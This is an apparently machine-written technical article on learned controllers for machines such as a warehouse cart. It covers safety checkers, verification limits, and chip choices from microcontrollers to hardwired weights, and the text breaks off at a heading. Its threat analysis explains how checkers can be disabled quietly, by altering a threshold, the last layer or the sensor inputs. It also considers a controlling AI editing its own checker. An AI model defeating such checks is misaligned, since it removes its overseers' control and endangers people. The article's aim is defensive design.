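# Neural network controllers on chips, and how hardware protects their safety checks

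## Learned controllers, checkers and who might alter them

A learned controller is a neural network that controls a machine by turning sensor readings into commands for motors, brakes or valves. Engineers have tried such networks in cars, drones and fusion experiments, often because they perform a task better than a hand-written control program. But the networks sometimes produce unexpected commands, so many designs add a checker, a much simpler mechanism that tests commands against a safety rule and blocks or replaces the ones that fail. Both the network and the checker run on a chip, and anyone who can rewrite that chip's memory can switch the check off, so the choice of hardware affects safety as well as speed and cost.

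### The control loop

Nearly every automatic machine runs the same loop. A sensor measures the machine's state, a controller computes a command from the measurement, and an actuator, such as a motor or brake, carries out the command. The sensor then measures the new state, and the loop repeats. In a thermostat, the controller only compares the measured temperature with the set temperature.

Training determines how a learned controller computes its commands. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method. The network issues commands in an environment and receives a numerical reward for each. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to increase the expected total reward. Nobody writes down the resulting driving rule, which is spread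 across the weights.

One example is a warehouse cart that carries boxes along an aisle and must not hit the wall at the end. Its network has 12 inputs: eight distances from a laser scanner, the speeds of the two driven wheels, and the distance and bearing of the next stop. The inputs feed a hidden layer of 64 units, followed by a second hidden layer of 64 and then 2 outputs, one for drive and braking and one for steering. Each hidden unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes on the result, or zero if the result is negative. The first layer has 12 × 64 weights and 64 biases, or 832 numbers in all. The second has 4,160 and the output layer 130, for a total of 5,122, or about 5 kilobytes at one byte each.

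### Why a full proof about the network is hard

Even a network this small has too many possible inputs to test them all. If each of the 12 readings can take 256 values, there are 2^96 combinations, and testing a billion per second would take a computer more than two trillion years.

Verification tools reason about whole regions of inputs instead. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the standard method. The tool takes a box of possible inputs and computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the network's output. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, it cuts the box in two, or separates the cases where a hidden unit is on from those where it is off, and tries again on each piece. This works on networks much larger than the cart's. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues,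 2026) lists control problems with networks of 275, 1,000 to 4,000, and 13,000 parameters, as well as an image classifier with 138 million. So a tool could plausibly prove a statement like "with the wall less than a metre ahead, the network never commands acceleration".

The trouble starts when the loop closes. A fact about one command does not settle where the cart will be after a thousand of them. Akinwande and colleagues write the machine's next state as

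x(t+1) = x(t) + (F(x(t)) + B·u(x(t)) + ε)·δ

Here x(t) is the state at step t, F describes how the machine moves on its own, u(x(t)) is the network's command, B is the command's effect on the state, ε is a disturbance such as a slippery patch of floor, and δ is the length of the time step. The machine avoids harm if no state it can reach at any step lies in the forbidden set. To check this, a tool has to push a whole set of possible states through the equation repeatedly. Doing so exactly is generally intractable for a nonlinear machine with a neural controller, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), so tools compute a somewhat larger set that is certain to contain the true one. Each step then starts from a set that is already too big, and the errors compound. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery system, explains that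 such tools therefore give guarantees only over a limited stretch of time.

Akinwande and colleagues report significant gains from their tool, but say that the best existing solvers do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous machines. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. A survey, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), adds that users can express only a limited range of properties, a problem that faster computers will not solve. For example, "stop before the wall" can be written as a formula over eight distances and two wheel speeds, but "don't frighten the staff" cannot.

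*Vancomycert* describes a method, VerSAILLE, that avoids the time limit. Engineers first prove in a theorem prover that a certain envelope of commands is safe forever, then derive from it a specification for the network. Any network that meets the specification inherits the guarantee. The method's developers demonstrated it on airborne collision avoidance. However, it requires a proven rule for which commands are safe in which states, and such a rule is already most of a checker.

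A finished proof covers only one set of weights, so retraining the network or tampering with its weights invalidates the proof. The proof may not hold on a different chip either. Ladner and colleagues had to fix the software version and the type of processor on which they judged counterexamples, because small rounding differences can change the result in borderline cases.

### What a checker and a backup controller add

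Checkers avoid most of this by leaving the network unproven. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes the arrangement. The main controller proposes a command, and the checker examines it along with the machine's state, then either passes the command or substitutes a safe one. In the version with a plain switch, which control engineers call the Simplex architecture, the substitute comes from a backup controller, a simple, verified program that takes over when the checker rejects the network's commands. For the cart, the backup can be as simple as full braking in a straight line.

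The checker must keep the machine in states from which it can still stop, a smaller set than the states in which it has not yet hit the wall. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. A cart at speed *v* with braking of strength *a* needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. If it brakes at 1 metre per second squared, the rule is 2d ≥ v², where *d* is the distance to the wall. The cart therefore needs 2 metres of room at 2 metres per second, and half a metre at 1 metre per second. A real checker adds a margin for the time that sensors and brakes take to react. Checking the rule takes one squaring, one doubling and one comparison, while the network performs 4,992 multiplications for each command.

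That difference in size is the main attraction. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the checker takes no more work when the controller is more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they retrain the network. The controller can even be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a checker that the US Air Force had begun to fit less than two years before, rolled the wings level and pulled up. However, a cart that brakes hard every few metres is useless even though it is safe, and Hobbs and colleagues do not regard a checker as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

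The best figures for neural controllers come from Shi and colleagues, who ran eight control systems a thousand times each, including a quadcopter, a balancing pole and a platoon of four cars. With the network alone, between 7 and 182 runs in a thousand broke the safety rule, depending on the system, with an average of 79, and none did once the checker was added. Zero failures in a thousand runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, and the proof covers only part of the mechanism. The quadcopter's checker computes a safe command, −0.48η − 1.29ω, from the craft's angle η and its rate of turn ω, and uses it whenever the network's command differs from it by more than 0.59. The researchers verified the formula against a model of the craft's motion but chose the 0.59 threshold through trial runs.

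The whole checker is three numbers and a comparison. Changing 0.59 to 59 would in practice stop it from ever acting again, but the code would still look normal.

### Three kinds of chip

How easily someone can make that change depends a good deal on where the number is stored. A microcontroller is a small computer on one chip, with a processor, some memory and pins that connect it to sensors and motors. It runs a program one instruction at a time. The program, the network's weights and the checker's thresholds are usually stored in memory that an update can overwrite.

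A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a grid of small logic blocks and switchable wires. A configuration file determines which circuit they form, and loading a different file changes the circuit. The checker can therefore be a separate circuit that runs beside the network and shares no processor with it. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) has its circuit fixed at the factory, and no later message can rewire it, though designers often include some writable settings.

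### What someone could alter

On the cart, seven things stand between a bad command and a safe stop, or could turn a good command into a bad one:

- The weights. Altered weights change how the cart drives. The checker still catches any command that breaks its rule, since it never relied on the network in the first place.
- The checker's logic, meaning the comparison itself or the line of code that calls it. Deleting one call leaves everything else in working order.
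- The checker's thresholds, such as the braking strength it assumes. Designers often have good reasons to keep these adjustable: Auto GCAS has a second mode with smaller safety buffers, which pilots select for low-level flying.
- The sensor readings. If the scanner reports ten metres when the wall is one metre away, a flawless checker approves the crash. The designers of Auto GCAS worried that a failed navigation unit could lead the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so they added integrity tests on its inputs.
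- The line to the actuator. A wire from the network's output straight to the motor driver bypasses the checker without touching it.
- The clock and the reset line, and the power supply with them. Weingart (2000), in *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, describes how an attacker who lengthens or shortens clock pulses can make a processor skip instructions or tests, and a checker is a test. Holding the reset line keeps the chip from running at all.
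- The update keys, the secret numbers with which the manufacturer signs new software. Secure boot (a start-up routine that runs only signed code) and attestation (a chip's signed statement of what it has loaded) both depend on keys, and a thief with the signing key can install a weaker checker that passes the signature test.

### Who might alter it

A part that one party can easily alter may be out of another's reach. The table shows what each party can usually alter on a cart with ordinary protections.

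| Who or what | Software on the cart | Settings, service port, update keys | Board, wires, power | Inside the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote malware | Yes, once it is in | If the network connection leads to them | No | No |
| The controlling AI, through software | As far as its permissions go | If they sit in software it can reach | No | No |
| Operator or insider | Often | Yes, as part of the job | For short periods | Rarely |
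| Owner who holds the device | Yes | Settings yes, keys with effort | Yes, with unlimited time | With expensive tools |
| Supplier | Before delivery and through updates | May hold the keys | Before delivery | Yes, if it designs or makes the chip |
| Random faults | Can flip stored bits | Can corrupt settings | Yes | Yes |

The second row matters when the controller is a larger AI system that can also write files, change settings or call an update routine. If the checker is a program on the same computer, such a system may be able to edit the checker, whether or not the edit would count as an attack. The cart's own network cannot rewrite anything, because its only two outputs go to the motors.

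Operators who disable a safety check rarely think of themselves as attackers either. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot in a study of Auto GCAS expected that a single false alarm would lead pilots to turn the system off. The designers provided an off switch, and pilots trusted the system more because it had one. A warehouse manager whose cart keeps stopping for no visible reason will also look for a way to turn the check off, so designers should expect operators to try to defeat the protection soon after delivery.

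The owner of a device has more time alone with it than an insider does. *Tamper Resistance*, a paper on attacks against secure hardware, describes a bank's security module that a service engineer could defeat in two visits, disabling the protective circuit on the first and extracting the keys on the second. Banks accept this risk because they keep the modules under observation and closely control service visits. The owner of a pay-TV smartcard can experiment unobserved, for as long as they like and on many cards.

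How far an owner will go to tamper with a device depends on cost. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on circuit boards, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024) note that the features an attacker has to manipulate on a board are a hundred to a million times larger than those inside a chip. An attacker can therefore alter a board with a soldering iron but would need a microprobing station for the chip. They cite the Xbox One, whose designers feared modchips, small add-on boards that owners solder into a console to defeat its restrictions. They report that Microsoft treated every exposed pin as open to attack but did not worry about tampering inside the chip, because that costs more than several video games. It may be worth the cost to a warehouse that runs two hundred carts and could move more boxes without the speed rule.

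Suppliers and anyone who intercepts a shipment on its way to the customer, which security researchers call interdiction, have the widest access to the hardware and are the least likely to be seen altering it. Harrison and colleagues think that work on detecting such tampering has been partly misdirected, since most of the well-known board attacks succeeded through design or implementation mistakes that careful engineering could have prevented. Random faults can do the same damage as a saboteur, for example when a stray particle flips one bit of a threshold.

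Designers have three kinds of defence against people with physical access, which Weingart explains by comparison with a bank. Tamper resistance is like the vault: thick steel, or a hard coating over the chip, makes alteration slow and difficult. It has limits, since thieves were already using towing chains and four-wheel drives to drag cash machines away, and the owner may never learn of a break-in if the burglar hides the damage. Tamper response is like the burglar alarm. The device detects the intrusion and reacts, often by erasing its secrets, though erasing a key is not much help on a moving cart unless the brakes also come on. Tamper evidence is like a seal that shows a visible break afterwards. It doesn't prevent tampering, and it is useful only if somebody inspects the seals on a schedule.

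Moving a check into hardware removes some write paths and leaves others. A write path is any route by which someone can change stored code, weights, settings or circuit configuration. If the cart's wall rule is a program in the same memory as the network, malware that takes over the processor can delete it. If the rule is a fixed circuit that compares 2d with v², there is no program to delete, and as Harrison and colleagues explain, attackers who work through software cannot change the metal and silicon. They can still overwrite a threshold that the designers left adjustable, load a new configuration if the circuit is on an FPGA that accepts one from them, or falsify *d* if the distance reading passes through software on its way to the circuit. Someone with physical access can tamper with the scanner, the brake wire or the reset pin. Cryptography protects a connection only if the parts at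 both ends can do the calculations, which a brake relay cannot.

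## Choosing a chip for the control network

The cart reads its 5,122 weights every time it computes a command but never needs to change them. On some chips, almost any program can overwrite the weights, while on others, changing even one requires manufacturing a new chip. Chips that resist changes also tend to be faster and use less energy, because the circuit holds only what one network needs. But their owners cannot correct bad weights, and trained controllers often need correcting.

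How much the speed matters depends on the machine. *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) gives typical limits on the delay between sensor and actuator: 100 milliseconds for driving at modest speeds, a few milliseconds for the inner loop of a quadcopter or robot arm, and 100 microseconds for the plasma in a fusion experiment. A cart moving at 2 metres per second covers 20 centimetres in 100 milliseconds. The sensors and motors use part of the allowed delay, so the network has less time than these limits.

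### Software on a microcontroller

A microcontroller stores the weights in flash memory, next to the program that multiplies them. The weights take up five kilobytes, which fits on almost any microcontroller. Even if each of the 4,992 multiplications took ten clock cycles, a processor running at 100 megahertz would finish in half a millisecond, during which the cart moves one millimetre. The chip costs a few dollars, and engineers can correct the network by sending it a new file.

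The update routine can rewrite the weights, and so can any code on the processor that has permission to write to flash, including malware. Someone could also rewrite them through the service port that the factory used to load them. Kheddar (2026) lists unpredictable timing as another drawback of general-purpose processors in *Reinforcement Learning for Hardware Acceleration and System-Level Optimization*, a survey of more than 120 hardware designs. A microcontroller that runs only the control loop mostly avoids this timing problem.

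### Accelerators with loadable weights

An accelerator is a chip, or part of one, that performs many multiplications at once. *HaShiFlex* (Herbst, Pellauer and Reda, 2025) describes how the common types work, including graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units. These accelerators load one layer's weights into rewritable memory, compute that layer, then load the next layer's weights and reuse the same multipliers.

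The weights exist in at least two places, the stored file and the working copy, and changing either one changes the network. The working copy disappears when the power goes off. If someone alters only that copy, an inspector who later checks the stored file will find it unchanged.

Accelerators suit machines that steer by camera, whose networks have millions of weights. They have far more computing power than the cart needs. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) lists a small accelerator, Google's Coral, at 60 dollars and 2 watts for four trillion operations per second. The cart needs about a million operations per second to issue 100 commands per second.

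### Reducing the network to small integers

Training normally produces each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, a format that covers very large and very small values but needs a lot of circuitry to multiply. Engineers who want a small circuit convert the weights to integers, a step known as quantization. They choose a number of bits *b* and take the largest weight in the layer, ignoring its sign, as the scale *s*. Each weight *w* then becomes

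q = round( (w/s) · 2^(b−1) ), limited to the range from −2^(b−1) to 2^(b−1) − 1

Suppose the largest weight is 0.8 and another is 0.26. With 8 bits, the second weight becomes the integer 42, which stands for 0.2625. With 3 bits, it becomes 1, which stands for 0.20. With 2 bits, it also becomes 1, but this now stands for 0.40 because 2 bits can represent only −0.8, −0.4, 0 and 0.4.

The simplest approach is to train the network in full precision and round it afterwards. Kresse and Lampert cite an earlier experiment on a real balancing pendulum, in which rounding a trained controller to 4 bits did little harm, but rounding to 3 bits or fewer reduced its performance considerably. Their own method rounds the weights during training. The computer keeps a full-precision copy of every weight but uses a rounded version in each calculation, so the reward reflects the effect of rounding and training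 can compensate for it.

Training uses slopes to find which way to nudge each weight, but a rounded weight changes in steps, like a staircase. The slope on each step is zero, so it gives no direction. The usual remedy, the straight-through estimator, ignores the rounding when it calculates slopes. Training then changes the full-precision copy of the weight by small amounts, and the rounded weight jumps when the copy crosses into the next step. The inputs and the outputs of the hidden units are rounded in the same way, with scales that training also adjusts.

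Once training ends, the engineers fix the scales and discard the full-precision copy. On the chip, each hidden unit multiplies integers and adds them in a register wide enough not to overflow. It then compares the sum with a list of stored thresholds to get the small integer it passes on. A 2-bit result needs three thresholds and an 8-bit result needs 255, so higher precision requires much more hardware.

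### Compiling the network for an FPGA

Kresse and Lampert turned their integer networks into circuits with FINN, a compiler that builds a separate block for each layer and links the blocks with short queues. The weights stay on the chip. The designer or the compiler sets how many multiplications each block performs at once. Performing more at once shortens the delay but uses more of the chip.

Kresse and Lampert trained controllers for five simulated bodies that earn points mainly by moving forward: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a running "half cheetah", a four-legged ant and a humanoid. For each body, they looked for the smallest network that performed as well as a full-precision one. They reduced the bits per weight first, then the number of hidden units, then the bits per sensor reading. Two or three bits per weight were enough in every case. The sensor readings were more sensitive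 to rounding, and the half cheetah needed 8 bits for each. They explain that coarse rounding gives the network identical inputs for similar situations, and later layers cannot recover the difference.

The circuits fitted a small Artix-7 FPGA with 10,400 lookup tables. A lookup table is the FPGA's basic logic unit, a tiny memory that gives one output bit for each combination of its input bits. The finished controllers used between 1,900 and 4,300 tables and drew an estimated 0.17 to 0.39 watts. Versions with 8-bit weights did not fit. With noisy sensors, the small networks performed as well as the full-precision ones or better, perhaps because rounding often removes small disturbances.

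However, a network counted as matching if its average score over ten training runs came within one standard deviation of the full-precision average, and scores in this field vary a lot between runs. A network could therefore pass with a much lower score. In the medians that Kresse and Lampert published a year later, the selected hopper controller scored 1,900, against 2,800 for full precision. They also note that a score doesn't measure safety. They took the speed and power figures from design software and tested the control only in simulation, so nobody has yet shown one of these circuits steering a machine.

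Particle accelerators are one application that benefits from very short delays. Anzalone (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* that trained controllers on dedicated hardware can respond within microseconds, in control loops too fast for methods that search for a good setting at every step. Researchers at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, compiled a neural network for an FPGA to regulate the magnet power supply of the Booster, one of the laboratory's accelerators.

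On an FPGA the weights are part of the configuration, and no program runs there that could address them as memory. But most FPGAs lose their configuration when the power goes off and reload it from a separate flash chip at each start. Anyone who can replace the file in that flash chip can replace the network. Kheddar mentions that FPGAs also support partial reconfiguration, which can swap one part of the circuit without changing the rest. Designers can make the FPGA reject files without a valid signature. The manufacturer can still correct the network fairly easily by retraining it, recompiling and loading the new file, with no new hardware.

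### Controllers learned as logic circuits

Since an FPGA consists of lookup tables, a designer can skip the arithmetic and train the tables themselves. Kresse and Lampert (2026), in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, did this. On the cart, their method would work as follows:

1. The circuit compares each of the 12 sensor readings with 63 thresholds and outputs a 1 for every threshold that the reading reaches. A higher reading gives a longer row of ones, like the column in a thermometer. The result is 756 bits.
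2. A layer of 1,024 lookup tables processes these bits. Each table reads six of them, which together pick out one of its 64 stored entries, and outputs that entry.
3. Another layer of 1,024 tables does the same with the outputs of the first.
4. The circuit divides the last 1,024 bits between the two commands and counts the ones in each half. A final small table converts each count into a command, so the cart has 513 possible settings for drive and 513 for steering.

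Training determines which six bits each table reads and what its 64 entries are. These are yes-or-no choices with no slope, so the algorithm estimates one from how the output would change if the table looked up its other entries.

The table below compares the two methods on the same FPGA model. The scores are medians over ten trained networks, in thousands of points.

| Body | Weight bits, hidden units | Delay, integer network | Delay, logic circuit | Score: full precision / integer / logic |
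|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2 bits, 64 | 2.3 µs | 0.02 µs | 5.6 / 4.7 / 5.7 |
| Half cheetah | 3 bits, 256 | 243 µs | 0.03 µs | 11.5 / 10.5 / 7.5 |
| Hopper | 2 bits, 16 | 0.2 µs | 0.03 µs | 2.8 / 1.9 / 3.1 |
| Humanoid | 3 bits, 16 | 15.4 µs | 0.02 µs | 6.2 / 6.0 / 6.1 |
| Walker | 2 bits, 128 | 162 µs | 0.03 µs | 5.0 / 4.7 / 5.0 |

The logic circuits produce an output in two or three clock cycles and score about as well as full-precision networks on four of the five bodies. The fifth, the half cheetah, still runs, but more slowly. Kresse and Lampert closed most of that gap with 16,384 tables per layer, but a circuit of that size needs about 32,000 tables in total, and the test chip has only 10,400.

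The logic circuits use an estimated 2 nanojoules per command, against 65 nanojoules to 80 microjoules for the integer networks. These figures assume that the chip works at full speed, which for the logic circuits is 100 million commands per second. If a chip drew the same 0.2 watts while issuing 100 commands per second, each command would use a million times more energy, around 2 millijoules. The true figure would be lower because an idle circuit draws less power than a busy one, but a cart would still gain little of this saving, and its motors use far more power than the chip.

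Logic circuits are also easier to inspect, because engineers can see from the wiring which readings the controller uses. The humanoid's controllers left about 100 of its 376 inputs unconnected, and the body's velocity readings had the most connections. On the cart, engineers could count connections to check whether a controller ignored the laser distance straight ahead. The drawback is that training takes so much more computation than running the finished circuit that it is feasible only in simulation.

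Converting a network into tables does not reduce the storage it needs. Two layers of 1,024 tables with 64 entries each take up 16 kilobytes, about three times the size of the cart's original weights. All of the tables are stored in the FPGA's configuration file and can be changed by the same routes.

### Analogue and resistive memory arrays

Every chip so far stores a weight as bits. A resistive memory array stores it as the conductance of a tiny device, which is how well the device conducts electricity. Trejo Pizzo (2025) works out such a design on paper in *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks*. Each device is a film of hafnium oxide about five nanometres thick between two electrodes, and a filament of missing oxygen atoms carries the current through it. The thicker the filament, the higher the conductance *G*. By Ohm's law, a voltage *v* across the device drives a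 current of G·v, so the device multiplies the voltage by its conductance. The currents from all the devices on one wire add up to the weighted sum in one step. Conductance cannot be negative, so the circuit uses two devices for each weight and subtracts one current from the other.

The same two terminals are used to read and write the weight. A low voltage reads it, and a voltage above roughly one volt changes it by moving the oxygen atoms. The speed of the change grows with sinh(v/V₀), which rises almost exponentially once the voltage v is well above the constant V₀. A write at ten times V₀ moves the filament about 55,000 times faster than a read at a fifth of V₀. Each read therefore changes the weight very little, but many thousands of reads can add up to one small write.

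To change the weights, an attacker needs control of the programming voltage, which is harder to get than write access to a file. But designers can't leave out the programming circuit because, according to Li, analogue memories of this type drift and need frequent recalibration, which means rewriting them. Trejo Pizzo's design also trains the network on the chip, so the machine would rewrite its own weights in normal use. By his figures, hafnium oxide survives between a million and a billion rewrites. He projects that such a chip would use several thousand times less energy than a GPU, but he bases this on equations and circuit simulation, not on measurements of a real chip. For a safety-related controller, drift is the bigger worry, because any proof about the network no longer applies once the weights change.

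### Weights built into the wiring

At the far end of the scale, the weights are part of the chip's wiring. The Immutable Tensor Architecture, which Li designed for large language models, does this because multiplying by a known number takes a much simpler circuit than multiplying by an arbitrary one. In binary, shifting a number one place to the left doubles it. To multiply by 7, the circuit shifts the input three places, which gives eight times the input, and subtracts the input once. To multiply by 0.375, it adds a quarter of the input to an eighth of it. The shifts need no logic gates, since the designer just connects each wire to a different position. That leaves the addition, which Li puts at 16 gates, compared with 250 for a general multiplier. The design omits weights close to zero.

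Once the factory has made the chip, nobody can change its weights through a file, a port or a voltage. Someone who wants a different network has to swap the chip or bypass it. Kheddar notes that even fixed chips usually keep adjustable settings for voltage and clock speed, so an attacker may still be able to disturb the calculation.

Li's model gives 4.05 picojoules per multiplication, compared with 201 for a GPU, a factor of about 50. Nobody has measured this on a chip. In the model, 160 of the GPU's 201 picojoules are used to fetch the weight from external memory. A model with billions of weights needs that step, but the cart's five kilobytes already fit on the chip, so most of the advantage would disappear. For a complete system, Li expects a factor of 10 to 15, because an ordinary processor still has to do part of the language model's work. The size estimates are also rough. Li calculates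 850 square millimetres for a chip with 1.1 billion weights, then gives 520 in the next line and explains the difference only with the words "optimized synthesis".

Li ran the design through FPGA tools, with mixed results. For a single neuron with 64 inputs, the hardwired version needed 788 lookup tables and the general version needed 1,425, or 1.81 times as many. But for a whole network with 16,384 weights, the hardwired version needed 170,502 tables and the conventional one needed 11,309. The device has 53,200, so the hardwired network did not fit.

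The reversal occurs because the conventional network reuses its multipliers for different weights, while a hardwired multiplier works for only one number. The conventional network uses 0.7 tables per weight, which is possible only if it shares multipliers. The hardwired network uses about ten, close to the twelve in the single-neuron test. At ten tables per weight, the cart's network would need about 52,000, five times what the small Artix-7 has, while the integer networks with shared multipliers needed a few thousand. Hardwiring makes sense on a custom chip with plenty of area, but it usually wastes space on an FPGA.

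Li also claims that putting the weights in the wiring makes a model harder to copy. According to Li, reading the weights of an ordinary model with software costs about $2,000, while reading them from the wiring takes microscopes, specialist skills and more than $50,000. This matters to a company whose model is worth stealing, but it has little bearing on sabotage, because someone who wants the cart to drive faster doesn't need to know the weights. Li adds that fixed weights produce the same power signature every time, so an attacker with good measuring equipment might recover them for less than $50,000.

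The main weakness of building the network into the chip is that correcting a fault requires a new set of masks, the stencils that a factory uses to pattern a chip. Li estimates that a set costs 2 to 3 million dollars for a 28-nanometre process, an older and cheaper generation. That is a few dollars per chip for a million chips, but 10,000 to 15,000 dollars per cart for a warehouse with two hundred carts. Correcting a fault in the network would cost the same again.

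### Changing only one or two masks

Chip designers have long been able to reduce that cost by using mask-programmed memory. Every chip has the same transistors in the same places, and the stored data depend only on which small metal connections the factory adds near the end of manufacturing, so two chips with different contents share almost all their masks.

*Ankhdjet* (Pai, 2026) applies this to neural networks with an open-source compiler. Each weight is −1, 0 or +1 and is stored as one transistor, which the factory connects to a "plus" line, a "minus" line or neither. To read a row of weights, the chip charges all the lines and then switches on the transistors in that row. Each connected transistor drains its line, and the circuit adds the input, subtracts it or skips it accordingly, without any multiplication.

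Pai took a chip design with 2,048 weights through all the checks that a factory requires, then repeated them with different weights, which changed only the geometry of the connections. He prepared two test chips for a shared manufacturing run for small projects, and the finished chips are due in 2027. Until then, the energy figures of about 1 to 1.7 picojoules to read one weight come from simulation. Three arrays of this size would be about enough for the cart's network, which has 4,992 weights apart from its biases, if a version with three-valued weights drives well. Kresse and Lampert's results with 2-bit weights, which can take four values, make that plausible. Pai estimates that even the largest practical chip on this old 130-nanometre process would hold only about 23 million weights.

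Pai's paper also shows how mistakes get into a chip that nobody can patch. Three short circuits had passed the standard layout rules, including one that would have tied all sixteen outputs of a sensing block to the supply voltage. Pai found them by extracting each block's wiring from the finished layout and comparing it with the intended circuit.

Converting the weights to three values carries a less obvious risk. When Pai applied the standard rounding rule to the published full-precision weights of a Microsoft model, 32 million of about 2.1 billion values differed from those in Microsoft's own three-valued release. Pai calls the result a near twin of the model, but a test or proof of one version does not cover the other, so engineers have to check the exact values that go to the factory. Pai's compiler can rebuild the weights from the mask files and compare them bit by bit with the original.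 This also guards against changes to the files on their way to the factory, the one remaining write path.

The commercial example is the chip company Taalas. Pai reports that its HC1 chip has Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model with eight billion weights, built into about 53 billion transistors on a modern process, and that the company changes the model by replacing two metal masks. He also reports that the chipmaker AMD announced an agreement to buy Taalas in August 2026. So hardwired weights work at more than a million times the scale of the cart's network. However, Taalas keeps its design tools private, so a customer can't repeat Pai's kind of comparison and has to trust that the chip contains the right model.

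### Fixing most layers and leaving the last one adjustable

Some designers want the efficiency of fixed weights without losing all ability to correct the network. Herbst and colleagues hardwire almost all of MobileNetV2, an image classifier, and keep only its last layer in rewritable memory. They round each fixed weight to a power of two, so that multiplying by it requires only a shift. For example, a weight of 0.26 becomes 0.25, and the circuit multiplies by it using wires offset by two places. Only the adders that sum the results take up space.

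The adjustable layer accounts for only 0.4 per cent of the network's multiplications, but it limits the chip's speed. They estimate that the chip processes 1.21 million images per second with the layer and 4 million without it. By their estimate, this makes it 20 times as fast as a GPU, or 67 times if the network is fully fixed. But their GPU figure is for a different and much larger network, because they found no good figures for MobileNetV2, and their figures for the chip come from design software. Li suggests a similar compromise for language models, with 60 to 70 per cent of the weights fixed and the rest in rewritable memory.

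A small adjustable part is convenient for retraining, since a new last layer can adapt an image classifier to a different set of objects, but it is equally convenient for an attacker. The cart's output layer has only 130 of the network's 5,122 numbers, about 2.5 per cent, but every command passes through it. By setting its weights to zero and its drive bias to the maximum, an attacker could make the cart accelerate no matter what the laser scanner measures, even if the other 97.5 per cent of the numbers were fixed. A designer who uses this arrangement therefore has to protect the last layer as carefully as a fully rewritable network.

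### The choice for the cart

The cart should use a microcontroller if only speed, energy and price matter. A microcontroller costs a few dollars and computes its output before the cart has moved more than a millimetre. The faster chips would not make the cart drive better.

A small FPGA is still the better choice here because it makes the network's weights harder to overwrite. The cart needs a processor for its radio link and route planning, and malware would arrive there. If the network runs on a separate FPGA, that processor's memory holds no weights for malware to overwrite. The malware would have to get a new configuration file into the FPGA's flash chip, which the designers can leave unconnected to the processor and load only through a service port. A second microcontroller with no radio would give much of the same protection for less money, but it would still run a program, and a bug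 or a bad update could make that program corrupt the weights. The FPGA also has room for other circuits that work independently of the network.

An integer network suits this chip better than a logic circuit. Kresse and Lampert's ant controller has hidden layers of 64 units, like the cart's, and used about a quarter of the Artix-7. An integer network also keeps the standard layers and numeric weights that most verification tools are designed to handle. The logic circuit's main advantage is a delay of 20 or 30 nanoseconds instead of a few microseconds, but the difference would not be noticeable on a cart. The engineers should apply the rounding during training, start with 8 bits for the sensor readings and 3 for the weights, and run all their tests on the integer version. They should also repeat those tests on a real cart before the carts go into service, since the published results come from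 simulation.

Hardwiring the network would close the last routes to its weights, but each new set of masks would cost more than 10,000 dollars per cart. That is too expensive for a network that will probably need retraining when the warehouse moves its shelves. The checker is also more critical, because it still stops the cart before the wall if someone alters the network. Its rule is much smaller than the network and does not change when the shelves move, so if the budget allows only one fixed circuit, that circuit should be used for the checker.

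## Separating the checker from the controller

Malware that takes complete control of the cart's main processor can delete any checker program running on it. File permissions and passwords don't help, because the operating system enforces them and the malware controls the operating system.

A checker on a separate circuit can keep working even if malware takes over the processor. If the processor has no way to change the circuit, the malware can only send it commands, and the circuit tests each one as before. Engineers can therefore show that the cart stops before the wall whatever commands the processor sends, without finding every bug in the processor's software. This is the main argument for putting the checker in hardware. The checker enforces only its own rule, so the malware could still deliver boxes to the wrong shelf or park the cart across an aisle.

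The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, is the best-known warning against removing separate safety circuits. Earlier machines in the same family had hardware interlocks, circuits that blocked the beam when the machine was in a dangerous state. The designers of the Therac-25 removed these interlocks and relied on software. Software errors then gave several patients massive overdoses, and some died. Even without an attacker, a mistake in the software could disable the protection when it was needed, because the same computer set up the beam and checked it.

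### The Simplex architecture

Most later work on separate checkers builds on the Simplex architecture, which *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) describes as having three parts. The complex controller runs the machine in normal operation and performs well, but it is usually too complicated to verify. The safety controller is a simple, verified program that can keep the machine out of danger. The decision module monitors the machine's state and chooses which controller's commands go to the motors. On the cart, the control network is the complex controller, the backup controller is the safety controller, and the wall rule is the decision module.

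Engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers on machines they could not risk damaging, and to replace a controller while the machine was running. If the new controller misbehaved, the safety controller took over. Others later applied Simplex to pacemakers, remote-controlled cars and aircraft.

Early versions ran all three parts as ordinary programs on one processor. The decision module relied on the operating system to give it time to run, on the system's drivers to deliver sensor readings, and on middleware, a layer of software that passes messages between programs, to send its commands. A proof of the module's code assumed that all of this worked, so the cart's one-line rule would depend on many thousands of lines of code that nobody had verified. If the operating system crashed, the module stopped too, and if a driver delivered an old distance reading, the module correctly applied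 its rule to the wrong number. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009), in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, point out that even formally verified protection at the application level leaves a machine vulnerable to errors in the operating system, the middleware and the microprocessor.

### Moving the decision to an FPGA

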